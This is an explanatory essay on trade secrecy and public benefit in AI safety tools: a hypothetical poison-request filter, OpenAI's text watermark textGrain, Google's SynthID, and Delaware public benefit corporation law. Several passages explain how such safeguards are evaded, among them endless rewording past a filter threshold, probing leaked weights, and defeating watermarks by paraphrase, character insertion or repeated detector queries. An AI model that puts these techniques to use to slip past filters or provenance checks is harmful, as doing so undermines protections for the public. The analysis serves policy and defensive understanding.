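# Trade secrecy and public benefit when a company holds an AI safety tool that others could use

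## What a trade secret protects and what it means to share a safety tool

A safety tool is software, a model, a method or a dataset used mainly to prevent, detect or measure harm from AI or other technology. AI companies build filters that block dangerous requests, detectors that recognise machine-written text, and tests that measure what a model can do. A company that builds such a tool may sell it, publish it or keep it to itself, and trade secret law supports the last choice.

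Suppose an AI company spends $10 million on a filter that recognises requests for help with making poisons, however the user words them. The filter would work just as well with rivals' models, and people would be safer if rivals used it. The company keeps it private because banks and schools pay more for the only model that has it. The dispute is hard because both sides can be right. Critics say nobody should withhold such a protection for commercial gain, and the company replies that it would never have spent the money if rivals could take the result for free.

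### What the law protects

The main federal trade secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its definition, in the government's official text of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* on govinfo, covers any financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including formulas, methods, programs and code, that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

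The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The same test appears in Article 39 of TRIPS, the agreement that sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection for members of the World Trade Organization. Under both texts, information can be secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A filter that combines well-known techniques can therefore qualify as secret if people in the field do not know the combination.

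These definitions apply regardless of what the information is for. A filter that blocks poison recipes gets the same protection as a soft drink recipe. But the information's value has to come from its secrecy, so a company that calls its tool commercially worthless weakens its claim. The directive also excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. A safety researcher who changes employers may keep using the judgment they have developed about what works, but may not take the old employer's dataset.

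Trade secret law protects the owner against certain kinds of conduct but does not reserve the knowledge itself. The US statute forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of confidence, but not independent derivation or reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it). A court can order a wrongdoer to stop using the secret and award damages, plus up to twice that amount in additional damages for wilful and malicious conduct. In exceptional circumstances, where an order to stop would be inequitable, it can let the use continue for a reasonable royalty.

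European law draws the same line, but it allows a contract to rule out reverse engineering that would otherwise be lawful. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy's observation that all ChatGPT users accept a clause forbidding it. They also describe a more basic problem. Trade secret law rests on the expectation that rivals will need roughly as long to work out an invention as its cost justifies. A rival can buy a lock and take it apart, but if a filter runs on another company's servers, the rival sees only which requests get through, so the secret may last far longer than the investment warrants.

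A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish enough for a skilled person to make the invention. In return, the inventor may exclude everyone else from using it, even people who invent it independently. The patent normally expires twenty years after the application, and then anyone may use the invention. A trade secret requires no publication and has no fixed term, but it can end whenever a rival works it out. Lemley (2019), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, writes that a company may still prefer secrecy because it is cheaper and quicker, since no government office has to approve it. Software developers have another reason, because the US Supreme Court made programs harder to patent in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). A company can also use both, patenting a filter's design while keeping its data secret.

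### The parts of a safety tool

A safety tool has several parts, which a company can publish or withhold separately. The poison filter starts from the idea that a small model can screen requests before the main model answers them. A written method explains how to build and train the small model, and code implements it. The weights are the numbers the small model learned in training, and the training data are the examples it learned them from. A threshold sets how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. Some other tools also depend on secret keys, strings of random characters that let only their holder sign, mark or verify material.

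Computer security specialists have long experience of deciding which parts of a system can be public. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should not depend on secrecy and should survive theft by the enemy. In modern practice, this means that everything about a cipher can be public except the key, which its user can replace if it leaks. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this principle to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding a good design adds some protection, because an attacker first has to find out how it works, but they oppose relying on it. An attacker can still find a hidden flaw, and the company has shut out the researchers who might have reported it.

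By this standard, a company can publish the idea, the written method and most of the code of a well-built tool without weakening it, but it has to keep the keys secret. The remaining parts are harder to judge, because AI differs from cryptography there.

The threshold is a good example. Hall and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know its details. Cofone and Strandburg, who study software that scores people such as loan and job applicants, set four conditions for gaming a score. The score must be an imperfect stand-in for what matters, people must be able to change the features it measures, the change must be easy, and it must improve the score without improving the underlying facts. Loan applicants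 cannot change their age, but someone who wants a poison recipe can easily keep rewording the request without changing what they want. All four conditions then hold for any filter that makes mistakes, so the exact threshold is a poor candidate for publication.

Sharing the weights carries a larger risk. Anyone who has them can run the filter on a private machine and try thousands of rewordings unobserved. The weights can also expose the training data. Hall and colleagues see this danger even when a developer releases only part of the weights or only lets outsiders query the model. The data may include private conversations and, for a poison filter, probably poison recipes, which makes the data dual-use, meaning they can help people cause harm as well as prevent it. The drawback of withholding the data is that outsiders then cannot fully analyse how the model behaves.

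A company can share information about a tool without sharing the tool itself. Cofone and Strandburg argue that developers can always disclose a system's error profile, meaning how often it errs in each direction and for which groups of people, without a legitimate worry about gaming or trade secrets. They would also have developers disclose the data's sources and statistics on how representative the data are. The company with the filter could publish the share of dangerous requests the filter misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks, and still keep the weights, data and threshold secret.

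Companies have a motive to present commercial worries as security worries. Asking who would gain from the publication of each part helps distinguish the two. The written method is mainly useful to competitors, who could build their own filter from it, while the threshold is mainly useful to attackers.

### Forms of sharing

A company can share a tool in five main ways, whether by choice or under a legal duty. The table lists them from least to most revealing.

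| Form of sharing | What others receive | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access as a service | Verdicts on the material they submit | All knowledge of how the tool works |
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator | Documents or code to inspect, but not to use or pass on | Secrecy towards rivals and the public |
| Licence | Permission to use the tool on stated terms, usually with code or weights | Ownership, any fees, and a say over who else may use it |
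| Publication of the method | A description from which a skilled team could rebuild the tool | Code, weights, data, keys and a head start |
| Open release | Code and weights, sometimes data, for anyone to run and alter | Keys, and the staff who understand the tool |

Revealing more of a trade secret does not always bring more safety. Access as a service reveals the least, yet it could put the poison filter in front of every rival's model within weeks. Rivals would then depend on a competitor, which would receive their users' requests and could raise the price or end the service. Confidential disclosure reveals much more. It lets someone check the company's claims, but does not by itself make any other model safer. Under the European Union directive, public authorities that receive a trade secret remain bound by their duties of confidentiality.

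Cofone and Strandburg also discuss confidential disclosure to independent auditors and courts. They warn that these intermediaries have their own interests, and one concern is who pays the auditor. They recommend phased disclosure, in which every developer supplies basic facts and must supply details if those facts look bad.

Licensing depends on trade secret law. A buyer cannot judge an idea without hearing it, and has little reason to pay after hearing it. The law lets the seller explain the idea in confidence and sue if the buyer uses it without permission. Lemley counts the power to sell an idea among the benefits of protecting it. A licence can also convey practical knowledge that no paper fully records, such as how often to retrain a safety filter as attackers adapt.

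Publication and open release are irreversible. According to the directive's preamble, the holder of a stolen trade secret cannot return to the earlier position once the secret is public, and the same is true after a voluntary release. Since a company can always widen access later, this favours starting with limited access for tools that attackers could study. But unfiltered models can harm people while the company waits.

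### Free riding and the reasons for protection

Free riding means using what another company paid to develop without sharing the cost. An invented example shows how it discourages safety work. Suppose the $10 million filter earns its maker $15 million in extra business while no rival has it, but only $4 million once they all do. It prevents $20 million of harm to the public when it runs on one company's model, and $60 million when it runs on every model. If rivals can copy it at once, the company would spend $10 million to earn $4 million, so it doesn't build the filter and the public gets no benefit. If the company can keep the filter secret, it builds it and prevents $20 million of harm. The other $40 million of harm still happens, although another copy of the software would cost almost nothing.

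Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat the failure to measure AI risks and to price their effects on outsiders as a market failure. They express the value of an AI investment to the firm that makes it as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, and λ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. E(X) is a private return. The harm that a filter would prevent among a rival's customers does not enter it, unless somebody pays the company for preventing that harm. Where the outcome of safety research is uncertain, the second term lowers the value further.

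Forcing the company to give away the filter once it exists would cost the company $11 million and gain the public $40 million, but a company that expected such a rule would not build the filter. A rule that required sharing but brought the company $7 million in licence fees would leave it with $11 million against a cost of $10 million, so it would still build the filter, and the public would get the full $60 million. Legislators rarely have such figures. The company knows its costs and likely earnings much better than they do, and it gains by overstating what it would lose.

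Legal scholars give two main justifications for trade secret law, that it deters misappropriation and that it encourages innovation. On the first, the US Supreme Court reasoned in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) that without legal protection, companies would spend more on guarding their secrets, and smaller companies would be least able to afford it. On the second, the argument is that the law holds off free riders until innovators have recovered their investment.

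Cofone and Strandburg argue that, of the reasons for protecting trade secrets, only encouraging innovation bears on disclosure required by law. When a statute obliges a company to give its method to a regulator, nothing has been stolen, and nobody has a new reason to spy or to hire guards. European law fits this view. The directive leaves in place rules that require holders to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, and it treats disclosure that the law requires as lawful. In the United States, a company may still have a constitutional claim to compensation, because courts treat trade secrets as property. But whether a law should require disclosure depends on whether that particular disclosure would discourage valuable work, not simply on whether the information is a trade secret.

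They answer that it often would not. A head start, network effects, patents, copyright or a negotiated contract price may repay the developer without secrecy. They add that the market rewards good innovation only when buyers can judge quality, and they classify AI decision systems as credence goods, products whose quality buyers cannot assess even after using them. The poison filter fits that description because a school that buys it can count the requests it blocks but may never learn of the ones it missed. A poor filter with good marketing could then earn as much as one that works, so secrecy would reward poor filters unless the company had to publish at least the filter's error rates.

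The argument about credit scores applies unevenly to safety tools. Attackers are a greater worry with safety tools, but a lender that copies a rival's scoring system mostly takes some of the rival's profit, whereas an AI company that copies a safety filter also protects its own users. Hall and colleagues add that the security industry heard similar warnings about innovation, yet growing openness does not appear to have hurt it badly.

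*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) warns that too much transparency could hurt smaller competitors more than big ones. A start-up that sells only the filter would be giving away its whole business, whereas a large AI company earns its money from the model and could give the filter away, as far as its directors' duties to shareholders allow.

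## OpenAI's delay in releasing a text watermark

A company may lose customers to a rival by using a safety tool, even if it can afford to give the tool away. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this problem with a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices that lets software recognise the text. The company had a working prototype by November 2022 but did not offer a text watermark to customers until October 2026.

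### From a prototype to a newspaper report

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who specialises in quantum computing, took leave in 2022 to spend a year on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he described the text watermark as his main project so far. It was meant to make it harder to pass off a machine-written essay as one's own, or to flood blogs with propaganda that seemed to come from many people.

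OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built the prototype, which seemed to need only a few hundred words of text to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson had also considered a simpler plan: OpenAI would store everything its models wrote and look up any suspicious text. But answering such queries could reveal how other users had used the model. It would also be hard to attribute text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

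Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases, but the company did not do so until October 2026.

The public learned how far the project had come on August 4, 2024, when Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum wrote about it in the Wall Street Journal. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces a passage from their article, which reported that OpenAI had debated the project internally for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told them. The newspaper also reported that, according to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. OpenAI's statement that day gave no numbers for either, and said only that the method was highly accurate and had a low false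 positive rate.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the company's server draws one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes only how the server makes that draw, not the model itself.

Aaronson's lecture explained the simplest case, in which several tokens are equally likely. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, set out the general rule, which they credit to Aaronson and Kirchner. The server puts a secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token into a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random to anyone without the key. This gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1. The server then picks the candidate with the highest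 value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave that candidate. Here is an invented example for the sentence "The weather today is ...":

| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| foul | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The server writes "cold". The exponent penalizes unlikely words, so "foul" is not chosen even though it has the highest r. It would have needed an r of about 0.93.

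Choosing the word with the highest r^(1/p) preserves the model's probabilities exactly. It is the same as choosing the word with the lowest −ln(r)/p. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate p. When there are several such events, the probability that a given one happens first equals its share of the total rate. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so "mild" is chosen 60% of the time, "cold" 30% and "foul" 10%, just as they would be without a watermark. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free.

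The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's prompt. It recalculates r for each token and gives the token a score of

−ln(1 − r)

The word "cold" in the example scores 1.61. In text written without the watermark, r doesn't affect the choice of words, and the scores average 1. A passage of 200 tokens then totals about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In watermarked text, tokens with a high r are more likely to be chosen, so the total is higher. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, the average would be 1.5 and the total about 300. A detector that flagged every total above 234 would catch nearly all such passages and wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked ones.

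The signal is weaker in real text because context often dictates the next word. After "the United States of", the word "America" follows almost regardless of its r, so its score doesn't help show whether the text is watermarked. Aaronson could prove an upper limit on how many tokens a detector needs, which depends on the text's average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each next token is. Mathematics and code are harder to watermark than essays because they leave fewer choices for the next token.

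Editing weakens the signal further. Since r depends on both a token and those before it, changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few. If the formula uses the three preceding tokens, scattered changes to a quarter of the text leave only about 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the scores intact. Aaronson expected the watermark to survive a few inserted or deleted words, but conceded that a paraphrase by another AI would defeat it.

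### Surveys and stated reasons

Aaronson had described the idea in public, so a law requiring OpenAI to publish its method would have changed little. The company was withholding the use of a tool more than the knowledge of how to build one, because only OpenAI could mark ChatGPT's text, and only someone with its key could check for the mark.

In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes these figures from the Journal's article, which took them from internal documents.

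The two surveys are compatible, since people may want others' essays checked but not their own. Some of the 30% who said they would use ChatGPT less might not have done so, and using it less doesn't mean leaving it. Their answer also assumed that a rival didn't watermark. Willison, a software developer, considered that condition the most important, because a determined cheat can switch to an unmarked model, so a company that adds a watermark loses customers without stopping the cheating. On this view, the availability of unmarked models supports both the commercial and the public-interest argument against watermarking, which makes it hard to tell which one influenced OpenAI.

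OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), in an update on the day of the Journal's article, gave easy evasion as one concern and did not mention lost customers. The watermark held up against local changes but less well against translation or rewording by another model. A user could also evade it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting them. This works because the preceding tokens in the edited text no longer match those the server used.

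OpenAI also worried that a text watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It warned that even a low error rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text. It had prioritized audio and images because it considered them riskier.

These concerns are reasonable, but they support different decisions. False accusations and stigma arise when somebody runs a detector and acts on the result. OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text in 2023 and let only researchers check for the mark, which is close to what it did in 2026. Easy evasion makes marking less useful, but a watermark would still make copied and pasted text detectable. The loss of customers, however, was a reason not to mark the text at all. In OpenAI's defence, a cautious company might not want to start marking text, because marked text stays marked and its writer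 could suffer years later if the key leaked or the company opened its detector to everyone.

### The launch of textGrain

In August 2026, OpenAI's help pages still described marking text only as a goal. On October 5, two months after the European Union began requiring AI-generated text to be marked, the company launched a watermark called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents textGrain as a response to that requirement.

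The release terms follow the law closely. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, for users in the EU over the following weeks. Text from both products would stay unmarked by default elsewhere. Businesses using OpenAI's API could turn the watermark on for selected models anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default.

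#### Its relation to Aaronson's method

textGrain borrows from Aaronson's watermark but is a different algorithm. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, trace it to two earlier designs. One is Aaronson's. The other is the red-green watermark of 2023, which uses a key to divide the vocabulary into two groups and then favours the words in the "green" one. textGrain also divides the vocabulary into blocks. From Aaronson's design it keeps the principle that the model's probabilities should stay the same on average over all keys, and its detector adds up scores of the same form, −ln(1 − Y), where Y is a keyed number between 0 and 1. Its way of choosing the token is new.

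So OpenAI did not just press the button that the Journal's source had described. It is not publicly known whether textGrain reuses any of Kirchner's code. Some of the watermarks most similar to the prototype now belong to other companies. Meta's TextSeal and the watermark that the French company Mistral described in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on December 2, 2026, both pick tokens by Aaronson's rule, with additions.

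The additions address a weakness in the original rule. The key and the preceding tokens determine r, so the same question can produce the same answer every time. textGrain lets the key influence the choice without determining it. Its first author, Li Xiang of the University of Pennsylvania, gave a Chinese science newspaper an example using a sentence about the weather (Fan, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose the model gives "warm" and "cold" equal probability. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, but a detector with the right key can tell which word was favored.

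This influence can be measured as a loss of entropy, or randomness. An even choice between two words contains 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice contains 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example removes 12% of the randomness in the model's choice. Under Aaronson's rule, the key removes all of it. OpenAI can set this percentage in advance as an "entropy budget". At each token, textGrain then uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for allocating resources, to find the choice that leaves the strongest signal within that limit.

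In theory, textGrain's watermark survives less editing than Aaronson's. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied how much editing a watermark can survive in a very long text of n tokens. They assumed that the share of tokens still carrying the watermark shrinks as n^(−a) and that the unpredictability of each token shrinks as n^(−b). In their basic setting, a detector can find Aaronson's watermark when 2a + b is below 1, but can find textGrain's only when a + b is below ½. For a text of 10,000 tokens with b = 0.4, and ignoring constants that the theory leaves open, about 6% of the tokens would have to keep Aaronson's watermark, against 40% for textGrain's. They attribute this difference to the finite table of keyed numbers that textGrain uses, not to its entropy budget. They also constructed a simple watermark that has the same entropy budget but can be detected in cases where textGrain's cannot.

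#### Test results and release

OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked passages. At that setting, it detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo adds that the rates were "substantially lower" in subjects that allow less choice of words, such as mathematics. Fan reports that the watermark caused no practically significant loss of quality in benchmark tests of OpenAI's Astra model.

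Small edits reduced detection much more than the 2024 description of the older method would suggest. In a test with 400-token passages, the detector found 92% of the unedited ones. That rate fell to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. Li said textGrain was mainly useful against people who copy and paste AI text without changing it.

The detector is not public. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use it, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, without identifying the user or revealing the conversation. OpenAI said it kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

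OpenAI also said it would release textGrain as open source, but no release of the code has been confirmed as of December 2026. Outsiders have still been able to test the method using the technical report. Sander and colleagues built their own version and compared it with Meta's watermark.

### False accusations in a thousand essays

Even with an error rate of 1%, the chance that a flagged text carries the watermark depends on how many of the texts checked carry it. In a hypothetical example, a university checks 1,000 unedited essays of 200 tokens each, and OpenAI's results for psychology apply to them.

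| | 200 essays watermarked | 20 essays watermarked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags (80% of watermarked essays) | 160 | 16 |
| Missed essays | 40 | 4 |
| False flags (1% of the others) | 8 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 62% |

The detector works equally well in both cases. But when only 20 essays carry the watermark, nearly four in ten flags fall on students whose essays do not carry it. If the 20 students with watermarked essays had each changed a quarter of their words, the detector would correctly flag only three or four of them, even at the 17% rate from the longer passages, and would still wrongly flag ten other students.

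The second case may be more realistic outside the EU, where ChatGPT's text carries no mark by default. False flags would occur at the same rate, but correct flags would become rare. The risk to each student also grows with the number of essays. A student who writes ten essays a year without AI has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag that year, if the errors are independent.

A correct flag can also mislead because, as Li pointed out, the watermark shows only that text passed through OpenAI's model. It cannot distinguish an essay that ChatGPT generated from one that a student wrote and ChatGPT polished. This supports OpenAI's concern about people writing in a second language, who may be entitled to ask for help with their grammar.

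A public detector could avoid many of these errors. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the university would expect about one false flag instead of ten. The detector would miss more watermarked texts, but perhaps not many more. Sander and colleagues tested their version of textGrain at that rate on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and still detected 89%. They used a different model and different questions, so the figure may not hold for ChatGPT, but it shows that a detector doesn't have to use OpenAI's 1% setting. The tool could also reject short passages and report the strength of the evidence instead of a plain yes or no. Mistral's detector, for example, gives a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high.

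Li raised a separate objection that better statistics would not resolve. With unlimited access to a detector, a cheat could keep rewording and resubmitting a text until the detector no longer flagged it. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) adds the danger of forgery, in which an attacker uses the detector's answers to write a text that appears to come from a particular company's model. It also proposes a partial remedy, in which the company marks its text with two keys, lets the public detector use one, and keeps the other for its own checks. In the paper's experiments, a private test with both keys caught most of the forgeries that had fooled the public detector, and access to the public detector made the watermark only slightly easier to remove. Meta's watermark also allows one public key, though the public test is weaker than the full one.

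Given these figures, a flag from a public detector could justify talking to a student but not punishing them. The risk of false accusations is therefore a good reason to set strict thresholds and limit repeated checks, but a weaker reason to leave the text unmarked.

### Google's open release and Anthropic's adoption

Google, by contrast, announced a text watermark for its Gemini models in May 2024, three months before the Journal's article. The watermark is part of SynthID, Google's family of watermarks. Google released the text version as open source in October 2024. It provides one implementation through Hugging Face, a popular library of AI software, and another on GitHub.

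SynthID's text watermark draws several candidate tokens from the model and picks one through a knockout tournament, in which numbers generated from a secret key decide each match. Google published the method and the code but kept its keys secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. Other developers can run the code with their own keys, but they cannot use it to recognise Gemini's text without Google's keys.

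Google DeepMind open-sourced its text watermark despite weaknesses much like those OpenAI had listed two months earlier. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported that the watermark survived light changes but was less reliable after the text was rewritten or translated. It also reported that a watermark's value depends on how many companies use one.

OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, including SynthID, but it published no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues found that in ordinary use each watermark could be detected in 89% of 200-token answers, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens for it to check, textGrain could be detected in 67% of answers and SynthID in 50%. The researchers work for a competitor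 of OpenAI and Google, and their own watermark outperformed both. Even so, their figures give little reason to think that OpenAI had to develop a new method before it could start watermarking text.

Anthropic based its Claude watermark on the text version of Google's SynthID, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Anthropic supports the watermark in Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026, and is working to add it to older ones. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic includes business customers by default. It marks text from supported models in all its products, including its programming interface and the cloud services that resell Claude. InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark adds no delay or charge and contains no information about the customer.

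Google's release therefore saved Anthropic from having to invent its own watermark, which is the benefit that advocates of sharing expect. But the code had been freely available for almost two years before Anthropic began to use it, and by then European law required a mark. OpenAI had access to the same code. Companies had a usable text watermark and chose not to switch it on. OpenAI did adopt SynthID for its images in May 2026 and for its audio by the end of July, and its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks both.

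This history is consistent with more than one account of OpenAI's motives. The company marks images and audio and lets anyone check for the marks, even though users could switch to a rival for that work too. This fits its claim that text is a special case because people can so easily reword it. It also fits a commercial explanation, since people who hand in AI-written essays have more to lose from a watermark than people who make pictures.

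The launch in 2026 is stronger evidence for the commercial reading. Rewording still defeated the watermark and false positives were still a risk, yet OpenAI released it where the law required marking. In the EU, its rivals had to mark their text too, so the condition in the 2023 survey question, that rivals did not watermark, no longer applied. Elsewhere that condition still applied, and OpenAI left the watermark off by default. A company that sincerely believed text watermarks did more harm than good might also have done only what the law required. But OpenAI had measured the risk to its business in April 2023 and left that risk out when it publicly explained the delay sixteen months later.

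## What directors owe shareholders and the public at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Both chose to incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe and to whom. A company that expects to lose customers by sharing a safety tool may argue that the law obliges its directors to put shareholders first. That argument would have suited OpenAI, which had learned from its own survey that a watermark could drive users away, but it overstates what the law requires even of ordinary companies.

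### How much an ordinary company may give away

People who hold that shareholders come first usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which Michigan's Supreme Court decided in 1919. In 1916 Ford Motor had a surplus of almost $112 million and could expect to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, stopped paying special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and set out to double the factory. The company could have sold more than 600,000 cars at the old price, so it gave up at least $48 million by cutting the price. Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

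The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders who had begun making cars of their own, sued and won a dividend of about $19 million. The court reasoned that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end. It accepted "incidental" humanitarian spending, such as a hospital for employees. The trial court had also blocked Ford's new plant, but the Supreme Court overturned that part of the order, as Kawaguchi notes, because "the judges are not business experts."

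Scholars disagree about how much weight the case deserves. Rhee (2023) calls its famous sentence about shareholders' profit a gratuitous remark. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?*, argues that Ford had sound business reasons for his plan. He needed cash for the huge River Rouge factory, and high wages kept union organisers out and his assembly lines running, which protected a very profitable monopoly. If Roe is right, Ford had a good legal defence but could not use it in court without hurting the brand with both workers and buyers.

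Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many major American disputes between companies and their shareholders, ruled similarly in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Jim Buckmaster and Craig Newmark controlled craigslist, a classified advertising website, and ran it largely as a free public service. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares and had started to compete with craigslist. To preserve craigslist's culture after their deaths, the two men adopted a rights plan, which in effect stopped eBay from selling its stake as one block. The court cancelled the plan, reasoning that the directors had chosen a for-profit company and accepted eBay's money, so they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

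The same opinion leaves boards wide discretion. The judge examined the rights plan closely because directors can use such plans to entrench themselves. For most other decisions, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake have decided properly. Under that rule, the judge wrote, the court does not question rational judgments about how charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. He did not order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements, and he suggested that the free ones help the business by attracting the users whom property brokers and employers pay to reach.

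A board can defend giving away a safety filter in much the same way. Suppose the directors believe that a poisoning linked to any company's model could lead legislators to restrict every company's models, that such restrictions would cost their own company $2 billion, and that sharing the filter would make them one percentage point less likely. The expected saving is 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million, which is more than the $11 million in business that the maker of the poison filter lost by sharing it in the earlier example. Nobody can verify the one percentage point, but the directors need only have looked into the matter and honestly believe their estimate. They could also argue that sharing the filter helps the company recruit researchers or earn customers' trust. They should not tell a court, as craigslist's directors did, that shareholders' returns are beside the point.

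The size of the gift limits this freedom. Delaware's corporate statute allows donations for the public welfare, but in *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969) the Court of Chancery required a gift to be reasonable in amount. A large AI company could easily meet that test if it gave away one filter, but a start-up that sells nothing else might fail it. When directors sell control of an ordinary company, the *Revlon* rule (1986) requires them to seek the best price reasonably available, so they could not accept a lower bid in return for a promise to keep the filter free.

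Shareholders cannot force a company to share its safety tool either. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should serve shareholders as investors in the whole market. An investor with shares in every AI company might well gain if one of them gave its filter to the rest. The court dismissed the claim. The law firm Morris James (2024) summarises the ruling as saying that Delaware directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company they direct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) adds that a board may still choose to reduce the harm its company does to others, though nobody can force it to.

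### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Section 365(a) of its corporate law, reproduced in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires such a corporation's board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. While an ordinary board may help outsiders as a means of making money for shareholders, this board may help them for their own sake. It could therefore give away the poison filter without estimating the odds of new legislation.

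Outsiders cannot enforce this balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. If a rival's model gives someone a poison recipe that the filter would have stopped, the victim's family cannot sue the filter's owner for breaching the duty, and neither can the rival that wanted the filter or a charity that campaigns for AI safety. One practical reason for this rule is that a company that promises to benefit humanity would otherwise owe an enforceable duty to eight billion people.

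Under Section 367, shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million where that is less. Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq in November 2026 made it much cheaper to qualify. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion. Even if the whole company were worth only that much, 2% of it would cost about $1.6 billion. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and at that price about 20,600 of them would meet the $2 million threshold. A well-funded charity could buy that many, but to sue on the company's behalf it would also need to have owned shares when the board made the decision.

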